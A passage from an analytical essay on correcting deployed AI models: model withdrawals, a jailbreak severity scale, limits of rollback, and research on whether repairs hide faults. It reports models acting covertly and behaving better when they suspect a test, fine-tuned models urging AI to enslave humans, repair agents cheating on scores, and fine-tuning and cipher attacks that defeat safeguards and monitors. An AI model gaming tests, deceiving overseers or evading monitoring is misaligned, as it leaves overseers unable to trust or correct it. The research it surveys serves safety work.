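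Her account makes the technical evidence for the order look weak, and it does not depend on Anthropic's word. Zvi shares her view of the flaw but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when officials asked. He argues that a government needs the power to demand this in an emergency and deserves some deference before anyone examines its claims.

A short voluntary suspension of Fable seems right, since the model was only three days old and few customers could have come to depend on it. It might also have left Mythos 5 with its vetted partners. However, Anthropic says it had received only verbal evidence of the flaw by that evening. If a company withdraws a model whenever an official asks, without seeing any evidence, a government can easily remove a product for other reasons. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Requiring officials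 to present evidence within a fixed limit of a few days or let the model return would address much of this concern.

### The repair and its price

Before the models returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train the classifier that now blocks the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time. The company says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure shows that Anthropic closed the gap Amazon had found, but not how well the classifier handles new versions of the technique.

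Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, experts in the same department that ordered the controls thought well of Fable's original safeguards.

Anthropic does not say how many more harmless programming requests the new classifier flags. Suppose it wrongly blocks one extra request in a thousand. A programmer who sends 200 requests a day would have one more blocked every five days, and a million such programmers would have 200,000 more blocked each day. An older model answers the blocked requests, so the programmer usually gets a weaker answer instead of none. Still, Anthropic lists debugging and fixing known flaws among the harmless uses that its classifiers are not meant to block, and the new classifier falls further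 short of that aim.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In July Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the severity scale it was developing with other companies. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informative) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

| Question | What lowers the score | What raises it |
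|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to the attacker's existing tools? | Other tools or models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and tasks |
| How easily can someone who knows the technique use it? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works almost at once |
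| How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | A trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is already public |

If the first score is zero, the review stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon or if combining it with another one makes it more dangerous.

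Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the technique added nothing to what other models could do, so it would be CJS-0. The National Security Agency evidently took it more seriously. The scale would have given both sides a testable question, whether weaker models could produce the same results, but it would not have settled the disagreement.

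The first question also means that a jailbreak becomes less severe as other companies release stronger models, even if nobody repairs it. That makes sense for one developer deciding whether to withdraw its model, because an attacker who loses access can use another model instead. But if every developer judges its jailbreaks against what rivals already offer, one careless release makes everyone else's jailbreaks look less serious.

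### Speed, precision and collateral cost

| | GPT-4o update | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From start of release to first correction | About 3 days | About 3 days |
| First correction | New system prompt | Access ended for everyone |
| Who decided | OpenAI | Anthropic, under a government order |
| What users had instead | The previous version of GPT-4o | Weaker Claude models |
| Time until users had a lasting fix | About 1½ more days | 19 days |

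Both developers could act within hours of deciding to. Anthropic's withdrawal was simpler because it only had to stop answering requests, while OpenAI had to load another version and keep the service running. But OpenAI could return users to a version they had been using the week before. Fable 5 had no earlier version, so its users had to use a weaker model until Anthropic and the government agreed on a repair.

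OpenAI's first correction was also much more precise, because it targeted GPT-4o's flattery and left the model's other uses alone. Anthropic might have done something similar by temporarily sending all programming requests to Opus 4.8, which would have left Fable available for writing, translation and most other work. But this would not have helped under the order, which restricted who could use the model, whatever they used it for. The order named only foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, as they would have if Anthropic had agreed to take the models off the market.

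The suspension therefore mostly harmed people who had nothing to do with the flaw, while an attacker who had already saved Fable's answers could still use them. One Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Camille Stewart Gloster, a cybersecurity adviser whom Zvi quotes, said that many companies with early access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. For these companies, the suspension may have increased the risk it was meant to reduce.

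Rolling back the GPT-4o update probably caused users little disruption, because they had only had a few days to get used to it. Users resisted OpenAI's later retirement of GPT-4o itself much more, because they had grown attached to the model.

### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes what a model does next, but it does not undo the effects of the model's earlier answers and actions. OpenAI acknowledged that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If someone quit a job because the flattering version praised the idea, withdrawing that version would not restore the job. OpenAI could search its logs for such conversations and warn those users, but that would mean reading some of their most private messages.

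Agents make rollback and withdrawal harder because they act directly on other systems. A company can cancel an order or restore a deleted file from a backup if it knows what the agent did. It therefore needs a log of the agent's actions, which the agent must not be able to alter, and someone has to review it. Stopping an agent suddenly can also do damage. If it is moving customer records between two databases and deletes each one after copying it, stopping it partway leaves some records in each database. The agent needs points at which it can stop safely, or the company needs software that can finish the job without it.

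Some actions are worth delaying so that staff have time to cancel them. Suppose a company holds every payment its agent makes for one day, but staff take three days to notice a fault. When they stop the agent, they can cancel the last day's payments but not those from the first two. A three-day hold would let them cancel nearly all the payments made since the fault began, but few suppliers would want to wait that long for every payment.

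Leaked data cannot be made secret again. After agents read 956 secrets on OpenAI's systems during the Hugging Face intrusion, the company could replace the passwords and keys among them, but nobody can replace a leaked medical history. A published method is just as hard to take back. OpenAI closed its agent's unauthorised submission on GitHub, but other participants went on to use the technique.

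A faulty model's answers can also end up in the training data of other models. People post them online, and rivals may collect them deliberately. The developer can also pass the fault on to its own later models. If OpenAI had trained a later model on the ratings from those five days in April, it would have rewarded that model for the kind of flattery it had just removed. A developer can easily leave out such data if it has recorded which version produced each answer. It has no such control over a rival's model, or over text that people have copied between websites.

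Stored memory is the least visible remnant of a withdrawn version. Many assistants save notes about a user for later conversations, and agents keep files of plans and results. OpenAI saw cases in which user memory made the sycophancy worse. If the flattering version saved a note that a user had an excellent business plan, the restored version would read the note and might treat it as fact. A purchasing agent could do more damage with a false note that its manager had approved orders of up to $10,000.

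After a rollback, an agent's memory may still contain faulty notes that the withdrawn version wrote. Resetting every memory to the day before the update would remove them, but it would also remove anything the agent had correctly recorded since, such as a supplier's new address. If the developer labels each note with the version that wrote it, staff can find and review the withdrawn version's notes. They also need to check any notes that the restored version wrote after reading those.

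## Whether corrections reach the underlying fault

A developer that controls a hosted model can change it at any time, but the change may stop the bad behaviour without removing its cause. Suppose a customer-service model tells people that their refund has gone through when it hasn't. The cause, which the developer doesn't yet know, is that customers' ratings during training rewarded the model for pleasing them. The developer can change the system around the model, retrain the model or replace it.

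The quickest correction is to change what surrounds the model. The developer can add a system prompt instruction telling the agent to check the payment record, or add a classifier that blocks any message about a refund that isn't in the record. OpenAI's overnight prompt change for GPT-4o and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 were both repairs of this kind. These repairs don't change the weights, so the tendency returns wherever the prompt or classifier is missing, such as in a restricted tier or a copy that staff use internally. A classifier that checks only refunds also won't stop the agent from falsely telling people that their parcel is on its way.

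Retraining a model on a few thousand honest messages about refunds changes its weights, so the repair no longer depends on an outer filter. But the model may have learned to be honest in general or only about refunds, and a test about refunds can't show which. Retraining may also make the model worse at something else.

Replacing the model takes the faulty weights out of service but doesn't change the training process that produced them. A new model trained on the same ratings will probably develop the same fault, and an earlier version may already have it.

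Retraining also makes the fault harder to study. A developer that has only added a classifier can switch it off in a test and observe the original behaviour. After retraining, the deployed model may no longer show that behaviour, so staff still looking for the cause need a saved copy of the old weights.

### The lake and the ocean

Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that repeated testing and repair will stop revealing faults while the most dangerous ones remain. He is writing about future systems that can do AI research, and the hope that a nearly corrigible system would help its makers correct it.

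Gillen compares their task to building a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake to test it in. The customer needs a ship that will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Early versions leak or handle badly when loaded, and the builder fixes these problems easily. Eventually the ship passes every test the lake allows, but it might still break up in a storm. To prevent that, the builder has to estimate the greatest stress waves can cause, work out how strong each part must be, and test the parts separately. The builder also has to allow for salt, sea life and mistakes by the crew.

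An AI system may at first have little control over its situation, have learned little since training, and not have considered how to improve itself. Later, in the same laboratory, it may have helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Researchers call such a change in conditions a distribution shift.

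Engineers who test a system before the shift remove the faults that appear then, but leave those that appear only afterwards. Gillen illustrates these later faults with two examples from human psychology. Someone may have an ambition they would pursue only if it came within reach, and may not know they have it until then. Someone else may behave well by imagining what a mentor would say, but only on subjects the mentor knows better, so the imagined mentor has less influence as they learn more.

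The usual and easiest way to remove an unwanted behaviour from a model is to train against examples of it. Afterwards, engineers can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the model to pass their tests. If they have only taught it to pass, they have also lost their evidence that anything is wrong. Shipbuilders can avoid this problem because they understand why a ship leaks and what a stronger plate will do in a storm, but AI developers can do little more than guess how a change in training will affect behaviour under very different conditions.

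Gillen therefore expects the correction loop to stop working because people will lose the ability to correct course. He considers this route to a corrigible system "near guaranteed to fail". He reached that estimate by imagining designs for an intelligent system and listing the flaws in each that testing would miss. He admits that someone looking for flaws may come up with many implausible ones. His argument that some faults will survive testing is much more convincing than his estimate of how likely they are to be disastrous.

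### Replies to the objection

Gillen considers the reply that each repair still reduces risk, and that better tools for examining a model's internals will reveal faults its behaviour doesn't. He agrees, but thinks the benefit levels off quickly once the obvious faults are gone. A long series of successful repairs doesn't show how much risk is left. The developer then has to decide whether to continue to more capable systems or stop until it understands how to build corrigibility that survives the shift.

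Perhaps developers could go through the shift slowly, testing and making repairs along the way. One commenter suggests taking the ship to sea for half an hour on a calm day, then studying the sensor readings before going further. The commenter adds that a builder can test for rust by soaking joints in warm seawater for a month and then stressing them. This is a good reply, because it lets the builder test some ocean conditions at the lake. But the rust test works because engineers know that rust weakens bolts and how to speed up rusting. Gillen also expects a system capable of AI research, unlike a bolt, to recognise tests and pass them.

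He doubts that reading the system's chain of thought would solve this. A flaw may not appear in its reasoning until something triggers it. Future systems may also be able to consider the consequences of writing down a thought before doing so.

Another commenter asks why the system couldn't report its problems as it encounters them. Gillen accepts that it might if the change were gradual, but thinks most such changes would be sudden, as when a person notices they no longer approve of a habit. The commenter replies that people often lose their religion in stages, with doubts along the way, and Gillen calls this a decent analogy. If an AI system's motives changed gradually like this, monitoring throughout its use might catch a change that tests before release could not.

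Gillen received feedback on the essay from Max Harms, whose version of the basin argument it criticises, and Seth Herd, another alignment researcher. Gillen says he has had some success explaining the objection to them in conversation. Herd had been more optimistic about the basin but now largely agrees that "there really isn't much of a basin". He still hopes that systems of roughly human ability could help researchers foresee how later ones might go wrong, and that fairly small changes to current methods might be enough. Gillen answers that uncertainty about the problem doesn't make any particular line of research promising.

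### Repairs that look better than they are

Researchers cannot yet test the objection on the systems it concerns, but they can check whether training hides faults in current models. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The aim was to reduce covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

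Covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold, but the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The models took fewer covert actions when they believed this and more when they didn't, so the researchers couldn't rule out that awareness of testing accounted for part of the improvement.

If a repaired model can recognise tests, its measured rate of covert action could be far lower than its rate in ordinary use. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the rest. Its measured rate will be 0.4%. In ordinary use, if it never suspects a test, the rate will be 4%. The study doesn't show that this happened with o3, but o3's low test score alone can't rule it out.

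A repair can also seem to work because the tests don't resemble the situation in which the model learned the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. Earlier research had found that this also makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. They then tried to repair the model, as a developer might, by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful answers.

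After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no bad answers to the eight standard test questions, about one in 2,400 (100 answers to each question from each of three trained models). When the system prompt asked for answers in the form of a piece of Python code, as in the original coding tasks, this rose to about ten in 2,400, still only 0.41%. The repair had removed most of the visible problem, and Dubiński and colleagues think such repairs can still be worthwhile if developers know their limits.

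The cue made a much larger difference when a single round of training mixed good and bad examples. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave bad answers 22.3% of the time if the prompt asked for the code format. Without that request, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. A developer whose training data accidentally included bad examples could therefore get a clean result on the standard test, which doesn't include the cue.

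In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no bad answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were bad when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

These results support Gillen's claim that training can hide a fault without removing it. But the researchers still found the hidden faults by rewording their questions, which was easier because they had planted the faults and knew which cues to try. A developer that discovers a fault in a released model has a similar clue if it has kept the conversations in which the fault appeared.

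### Automated repair and hidden tests

Repairs hold up better when researchers train and test against a fault in several forms. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to repair ten kinds of fault, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and shared their results.

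Each fault had three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for the agents to improve on. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If a method raises a model's score from 0.5 to 0.8, and a perfect score is 1, it has closed 60% of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. An agent therefore couldn't make up for neglecting one form of a fault by doing very well on the others.

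The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected any code that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The researchers also excluded methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. Anthropic, which supported the work, reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

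Chen and colleagues then checked whether the repairs worked beyond the benchmarks the agents had optimised for. On a separate benchmark the agents didn't know about, the top method for each of the ten faults improved on the original model. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every comparison, they reduced bad behaviour under Petri, an auditing tool that simulates adversarial conversations. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A developer that trains against a single test to repair a fault may well get a model that has learned little beyond how to pass that test.

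The agents' methods also did better than proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The costs are easier to compare, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers received $150 an hour.

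In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet had to reduce all ten faults together, because repairing one can worsen another. The researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the faults, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, this score comes from the Petri audit that Sonnet was optimising for, so it is weaker evidence than the results on the hidden benchmark in the main experiment.

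Automated repair also needs its own monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method, but they warn that an agent that tried harder to cheat could tamper with the scoring or manipulate the tests.

The study makes a good case that repair is becoming easy once somebody has described a fault and built varied tests for it. Gillen seems wrong to consider work on the visible faults of language models already in use a waste of time, since a model that stops revealing private information is safer for its users whatever later systems do. But the hidden benchmarks contained new questions about a known fault, so in Gillen's terms they were still on the lake. Chen and colleagues did not test for faults too rare or too new to have a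 benchmark, or for ones that appear only when an agent works for days. They also did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Finding the cause

A developer can use deployment controls to notice a fault, limit the damage and deliver a repair, but it still has to find the cause. Monitoring provides the examples to start from. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that would turn a few records of a new failure into a realistic test that the model would find hard to recognise as a test. A developer could then measure a fault much sooner after an alarm, though someone would still have to notice the first few cases.

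The developer of the refund agent could retrain it on some of the logged failures and test it on the rest. It should also test the agent's honesty about deliveries and complaints, using messages similar to those the agent answered falsely. It could then release the retrained agent to 1% of customers, with the refund classifier still in place. If the agent now tells the truth about refunds but lies about deliveries, the retraining was too narrow, and staff have a reason to examine the ratings that rewarded it for pleasing customers.

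## Restricting access to fine-tuning

A customer who fine-tunes a repaired model can undo the repair, sometimes without meaning to. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore has to decide who may retrain its models, on what data, and how to test the result.

In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer never receives the weights. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual procedure, in which the customer uploads a file of example prompts, each paired with the answer the model should give. OpenAI trains a copy of the model on this file, which changes the copy's weights so that it produces similar answers. The variant stays on OpenAI's servers, and the customer uses it by including its identifier in API requests. A travel company might upload a hundred old emails to get a variant that sorts complaints the way its staff do.

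OpenAI has also sold reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies prompts and a grader that scores each response. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists only o4-mini as supporting this method.

Fine-tuning is the most direct way for an outsider to change how a hosted model behaves. Unlike a prompt, it changes the weights that produce the model's trained refusals. For example, OpenAI's own GPT-5.6-Cyber answers most of the hacking requests that the model it came from refuses. Customers have less data and expertise than OpenAI, but they may not need much of either.

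### How little training it takes

In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested OpenAI's public fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a 2024 policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), members of the team report that ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to break the model's safeguards. The fine-tuned versions complied with a wide range of harmful requests, such as those for malware and hate speech.

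Ten examples is also the minimum that OpenAI's service accepts, and the company says customers usually see improvements with 50 to 100. A cap on the size of the training file would therefore stop useful training before it stopped harmful training.

The team also fine-tuned models on common, harmless datasets, and this weakened the safeguards too, though less. The training rewarded the model for doing the new task well and did nothing to preserve its refusals. A customer can therefore make a model less safe by accident. Stanford HAI concludes that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, even though customers cannot access the weights directly.

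GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, and some early attacks that edit weights directly have less effect on modern open models, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared attacks and defences under the same conditions. The paper also found that harmless training samples could still compromise safety-trained models.

### Emergent misalignment

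Qi and colleagues measured whether a variant would still refuse harmful requests. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that learning to write insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and got code with an unmentioned security flaw. Dubiński and colleagues later tried to repair the bad behavior that such training causes.

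They then asked the variant eight selected questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers saw the effect in several other models, most strongly in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

The flawed code alone did not cause the effect. A variant trained on the same kind of code did not become broadly misaligned if the users in its training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misaligned variant seems to have learned something from the assistant's apparent willingness to harm an unsuspecting user. The amount of data also mattered, since training on only 500 different examples produced much less misalignment.

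Later research offers two compatible explanations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for patterns of internal activity that changed during such training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes one pattern that became more active in misaligned variants and was associated with morally questionable characters in the model's initial training text. Artificially strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. On this account, the model already has a representation of a malicious character, and fine-tuning on bad code or bad car-repair advice makes it act more like that character.

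This doesn't explain why a model trained to write bad code also changes in other ways. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained models on bad medical advice. To confine the fault to medicine, they had to penalise the model for changing its answers on other subjects. A general fault was easier to learn and more stable than one confined to medicine, so ordinary training tends to produce it first.

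The OpenAI team found that about 120 good examples were enough to remove the visible misalignment from a variant trained on insecure code. But much longer repairs by Dubiński and colleagues left some misalignment that a cue in the prompt could bring out.

A software company could run into this problem by fine-tuning a model on its own old code. Real code archives are rarely as bad as Betley and colleagues' training set, in which every example had a flaw. But Dubiński and colleagues found, using mixed training sets, that a minority of flawed examples can be enough to cause the problem if the prompt resembles the training data, as a company's prompts usually will.

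### Controls before and during training

A provider can first limit who may fine-tune its models. It could require an identity check, or a record of ordinary use, before it accepts a training file. This deters people who would open a new account for each attempt, but it does not stop honest customers from accidentally weakening the safeguards with their data.

The choice of model probably matters more. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025. A GPT-4.1 variant that has lost all its refusals can still do only what GPT-4.1 can, plus whatever the customer's data teaches it. The same accident with GPT-6 Astra could give a customer hacking abilities that even vetted defenders have trouble getting. Keeping the strongest models out of the fine-tuning service limits the damage even if every later control fails, but it leaves customers able to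 customise only older models.

Providers can also screen the training data. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, checks uploaded data for harmful content and stops the job if it finds too much. It then tells the customer which categories failed. Screening catches careless or obvious misuse, but a training set can teach harmful behaviour even when every example looks acceptable on its own.

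Screening also rejects data that seems fine. In a forum thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, an OpenAI customer says the company rejected clean training files for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini as unsafe without saying what was wrong. Another complains of spending time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later. Nobody outside OpenAI can check these claims without the files, but a customer who doesn't know which example caused a rejection can't easily fix it.

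A provider also controls the training process. It can mix safety examples into the customer's data, penalise changes that weaken refusals, or fix settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the weights. Training only a small set of added weights, as many services already do to save computing, doesn't protect the model by itself. Turner, Soligo and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with a very small set. Mixing in safety examples seems more promising for accidental damage, since the customer isn't trying to defeat it.

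Li and colleagues tested defences applied before, during and after training against attacks made at the other stages. A defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. A provider therefore needs controls at several points and has to test them together.

### Testing the finished variant

After training, OpenAI tests each variant in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI blocks the variant if the number of failed answers in any category exceeds that category's preset threshold. The customer learns which categories failed and can change the data and try again. Microsoft also tests variants for harmful answers before customers can use them.

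Every customer's variant must pass a test before release, like those developers use for their own models. The test can catch accidental damage that inspecting the data would not reveal. However, none of OpenAI's 13 test categories covers deception or insecure code. Betley and colleagues' variant still refused many directly harmful requests, so it might pass a test that mainly measures refusals.

Changes to the safety tests also cause problems. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a variant of GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's tests although an earlier variant, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. A reply in the thread says OpenAI had made an update to stop this happening again. A provider that deliberately makes its tests stricter also has to decide whether to retest the variants that passed the old tests, because customers may have been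 using those variants for months.

A more thorough test uses an AI agent as an auditor. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it for a risk score. The agent could question both models and compare their answers to look for damage that a particular training file might cause. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs, it detected 56.2% of adversarial ones across eight strong kinds of attack. It had more difficulty with harmless training that subtly weakened a model's safety.

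The auditor misses nearly half of deliberate attacks, but its false alarms are much easier to handle than those of a monitor on conversations because it examines each variant only once. Suppose customers train 10,000 variants and 20 of them are malicious. The auditor would flag 11 of the malicious variants and about 100 harmless ones, so about one flag in ten would be real. Staff could spend an hour on each flag and finish in three weeks. The other nine malicious variants would go into use, and only monitoring could then catch them.

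### Monitoring variants in use: the CIFR experiments

OpenAI screens requests to GPT-5 and later models. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, then loses access if it continues, usually after seven days. The models in OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning are older than GPT-5. The company runs safety checks on all variants, but does not say that this particular process covers them.

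Fine-tuning makes monitoring harder because a customer can train a variant to understand harmful requests that an outside monitor doesn't recognise. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) introduced the benchmark CIFR (Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness) for this problem. The researchers made ordinary variants of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, for tasks such as general conversation and questions about proteins, and seven malicious variants that answered disguised harmful requests.

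The researchers' own defence was a linear probe, like the ones Anthropic uses. Because fine-tuning changes the internal activity that a probe scores, they trained a single probe on several variants of the model, both ordinary and malicious. They then tested it on new requests, including some disguised in ways they had left out of its training.

They compared it with three other monitors: OpenAI's standard moderation classifier, a leading language model instructed to watch for disguised messages, and the fine-tuned variant itself, which they asked whether a request was harmful. The table gives the lowest accuracy each monitor reached on any dataset in the group.

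| Monitor | Ordinary variants | Disguises used to train the probe | Disguises left out of its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | 65.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate language model | 83.0% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
| The variant itself | 86.0% | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| Probe | 99.6% | 100% | 96.8% |

The probe had the advantage of performing well on every disguise. The separate language model beat it on one disguise, scoring 100% to the probe's 96.8%, but missed more than half of the requests with another. The variant judged requests to itself fairly well, but its reports are not dependable because an attacker could train it to give false ones. The moderation classifier, which represents ordinary data screening, detected almost nothing.

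The probe did poorly on new disguises when the researchers trained it only on undisguised requests. Adding one kind of disguise to the training data improved it greatly, and adding more kinds helped a little more. A provider would therefore need some examples of real attacks, but not every version of them.

The researchers also found that signs of harm were spread widely through the model's activity. They fitted a probe, removed the pattern it had used, and fitted another to what was left. After 100 rounds, a probe could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A provider could therefore run several probes that use different patterns, since a single probe might miss some kinds of harm.

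The researchers did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and train their variant to evade it. For a public fine-tuning service, this is the most important test, because attackers can choose the training data. The probe is also designed to detect harmful requests, so it would probably miss an emergently misaligned variant that gives a dangerous answer to an innocent question.

### What no checker can decide

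Better tests will find more faults, but no general test can guarantee that a modified agent will always accept correction. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) first designs an agent that ranks deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects above its task. Under his assumptions, this agent is corrigible. He then proves the limit on testing for agents that an attacker has changed in an arbitrary way, which can include overwriting those values.

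His proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program. Suppose a perfect checker could decide, for any agent and its surroundings, whether the agent would ever resist correction. Take any program P and build an agent that obeys its overseers while running P in the background, but disables its off-switch if P finishes. This agent resists correction only if P finishes, so the checker's answer would also reveal whether P finishes. Since no program can do that for every P, the perfect checker cannot exist.

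The result rules out a single checker that works for all agents over unlimited time. It does not show that any particular fine-tuned model is impossible to check, and most customers' variants are nothing like the agent in the proof. A model with fixed weights and limited memory has a finite number of possible states, so someone could in principle check them all, though there are far too many to do so in practice. An agent that can write files, run code and start copies of itself with no time limit is closer to the case Nayebi describes.

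Checking becomes possible if it covers only a limited number of steps. Nayebi proves that the check then takes a reasonable amount of time, as long as the limit doesn't grow too fast with the size of the agent's description. For the agent above, a checker would run the first million steps and report whether the off-switch still worked. If P finishes one step later, the report is still correct but no longer protects anyone. Nayebi's method can also keep the weights and users' data private by revealing only whether the agent passed, which would help an outside auditor check a company's private variant.

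Any check that samples an agent's behaviour also leaves some uncertainty. As in a staged release, a series of clean runs only puts an upper limit on how often the agent fails.

Nayebi says his results are not a ready-made solution for today's language models. They do support the practical policy of approving a variant for a limited period and then testing it again. They also support controlling the training rather than inspecting only its result. A provider that knows the original model, the data and the training method has much less to rule out than someone examining an unknown agent, although nobody has proved that this knowledge makes a language model's corrigibility decidable.

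### OpenAI closes its service

OpenAI launched fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, and reported in an older post that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing the self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to its published timeline, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model were barred from starting as of 7 May 2026, the day OpenAI announced the change. On 2 July, it stopped new training for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start training jobs from 6 January 2027.

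Customers may keep using their existing fine-tuned variants until OpenAI retires the base models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) lists GPT-4.1 nano among the models OpenAI retired on that date, along with their variants. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired o4-mini on October 23, which ended the only option for reinforcement fine-tuning.

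The remaining models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all shut down on 14 January 2027, so a variant trained on the last possible day will work for little more than a week. OpenAI announced this on 14 October, three months ahead. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less. It does not explain the shorter notice. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

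OpenAI says it is closing the platform because demand is falling. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions much better and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Only a year earlier, it had recommended fine-tuning as one of seven lessons for companies adopting AI.

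Neither the quoted email nor the timeline mentions safety. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guesses that OpenAI wants to save money, and another user elsewhere suspects a shortage of computing power. Both guesses are plausible because a provider has to store, test and serve thousands of private variants. Safety may also have played a part, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that it did.

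Whatever the reason, the closure makes OpenAI's models easier to correct. Once the last fine-tuned variants are gone, a repair to a current model will reach all its self-serve customers at once, because none of them will have a private version that needs separate repair and testing. A customer who relies on a long prompt will still have to check that it works after an update, but the underlying model will be the one OpenAI tested.

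### What customers and researchers lose

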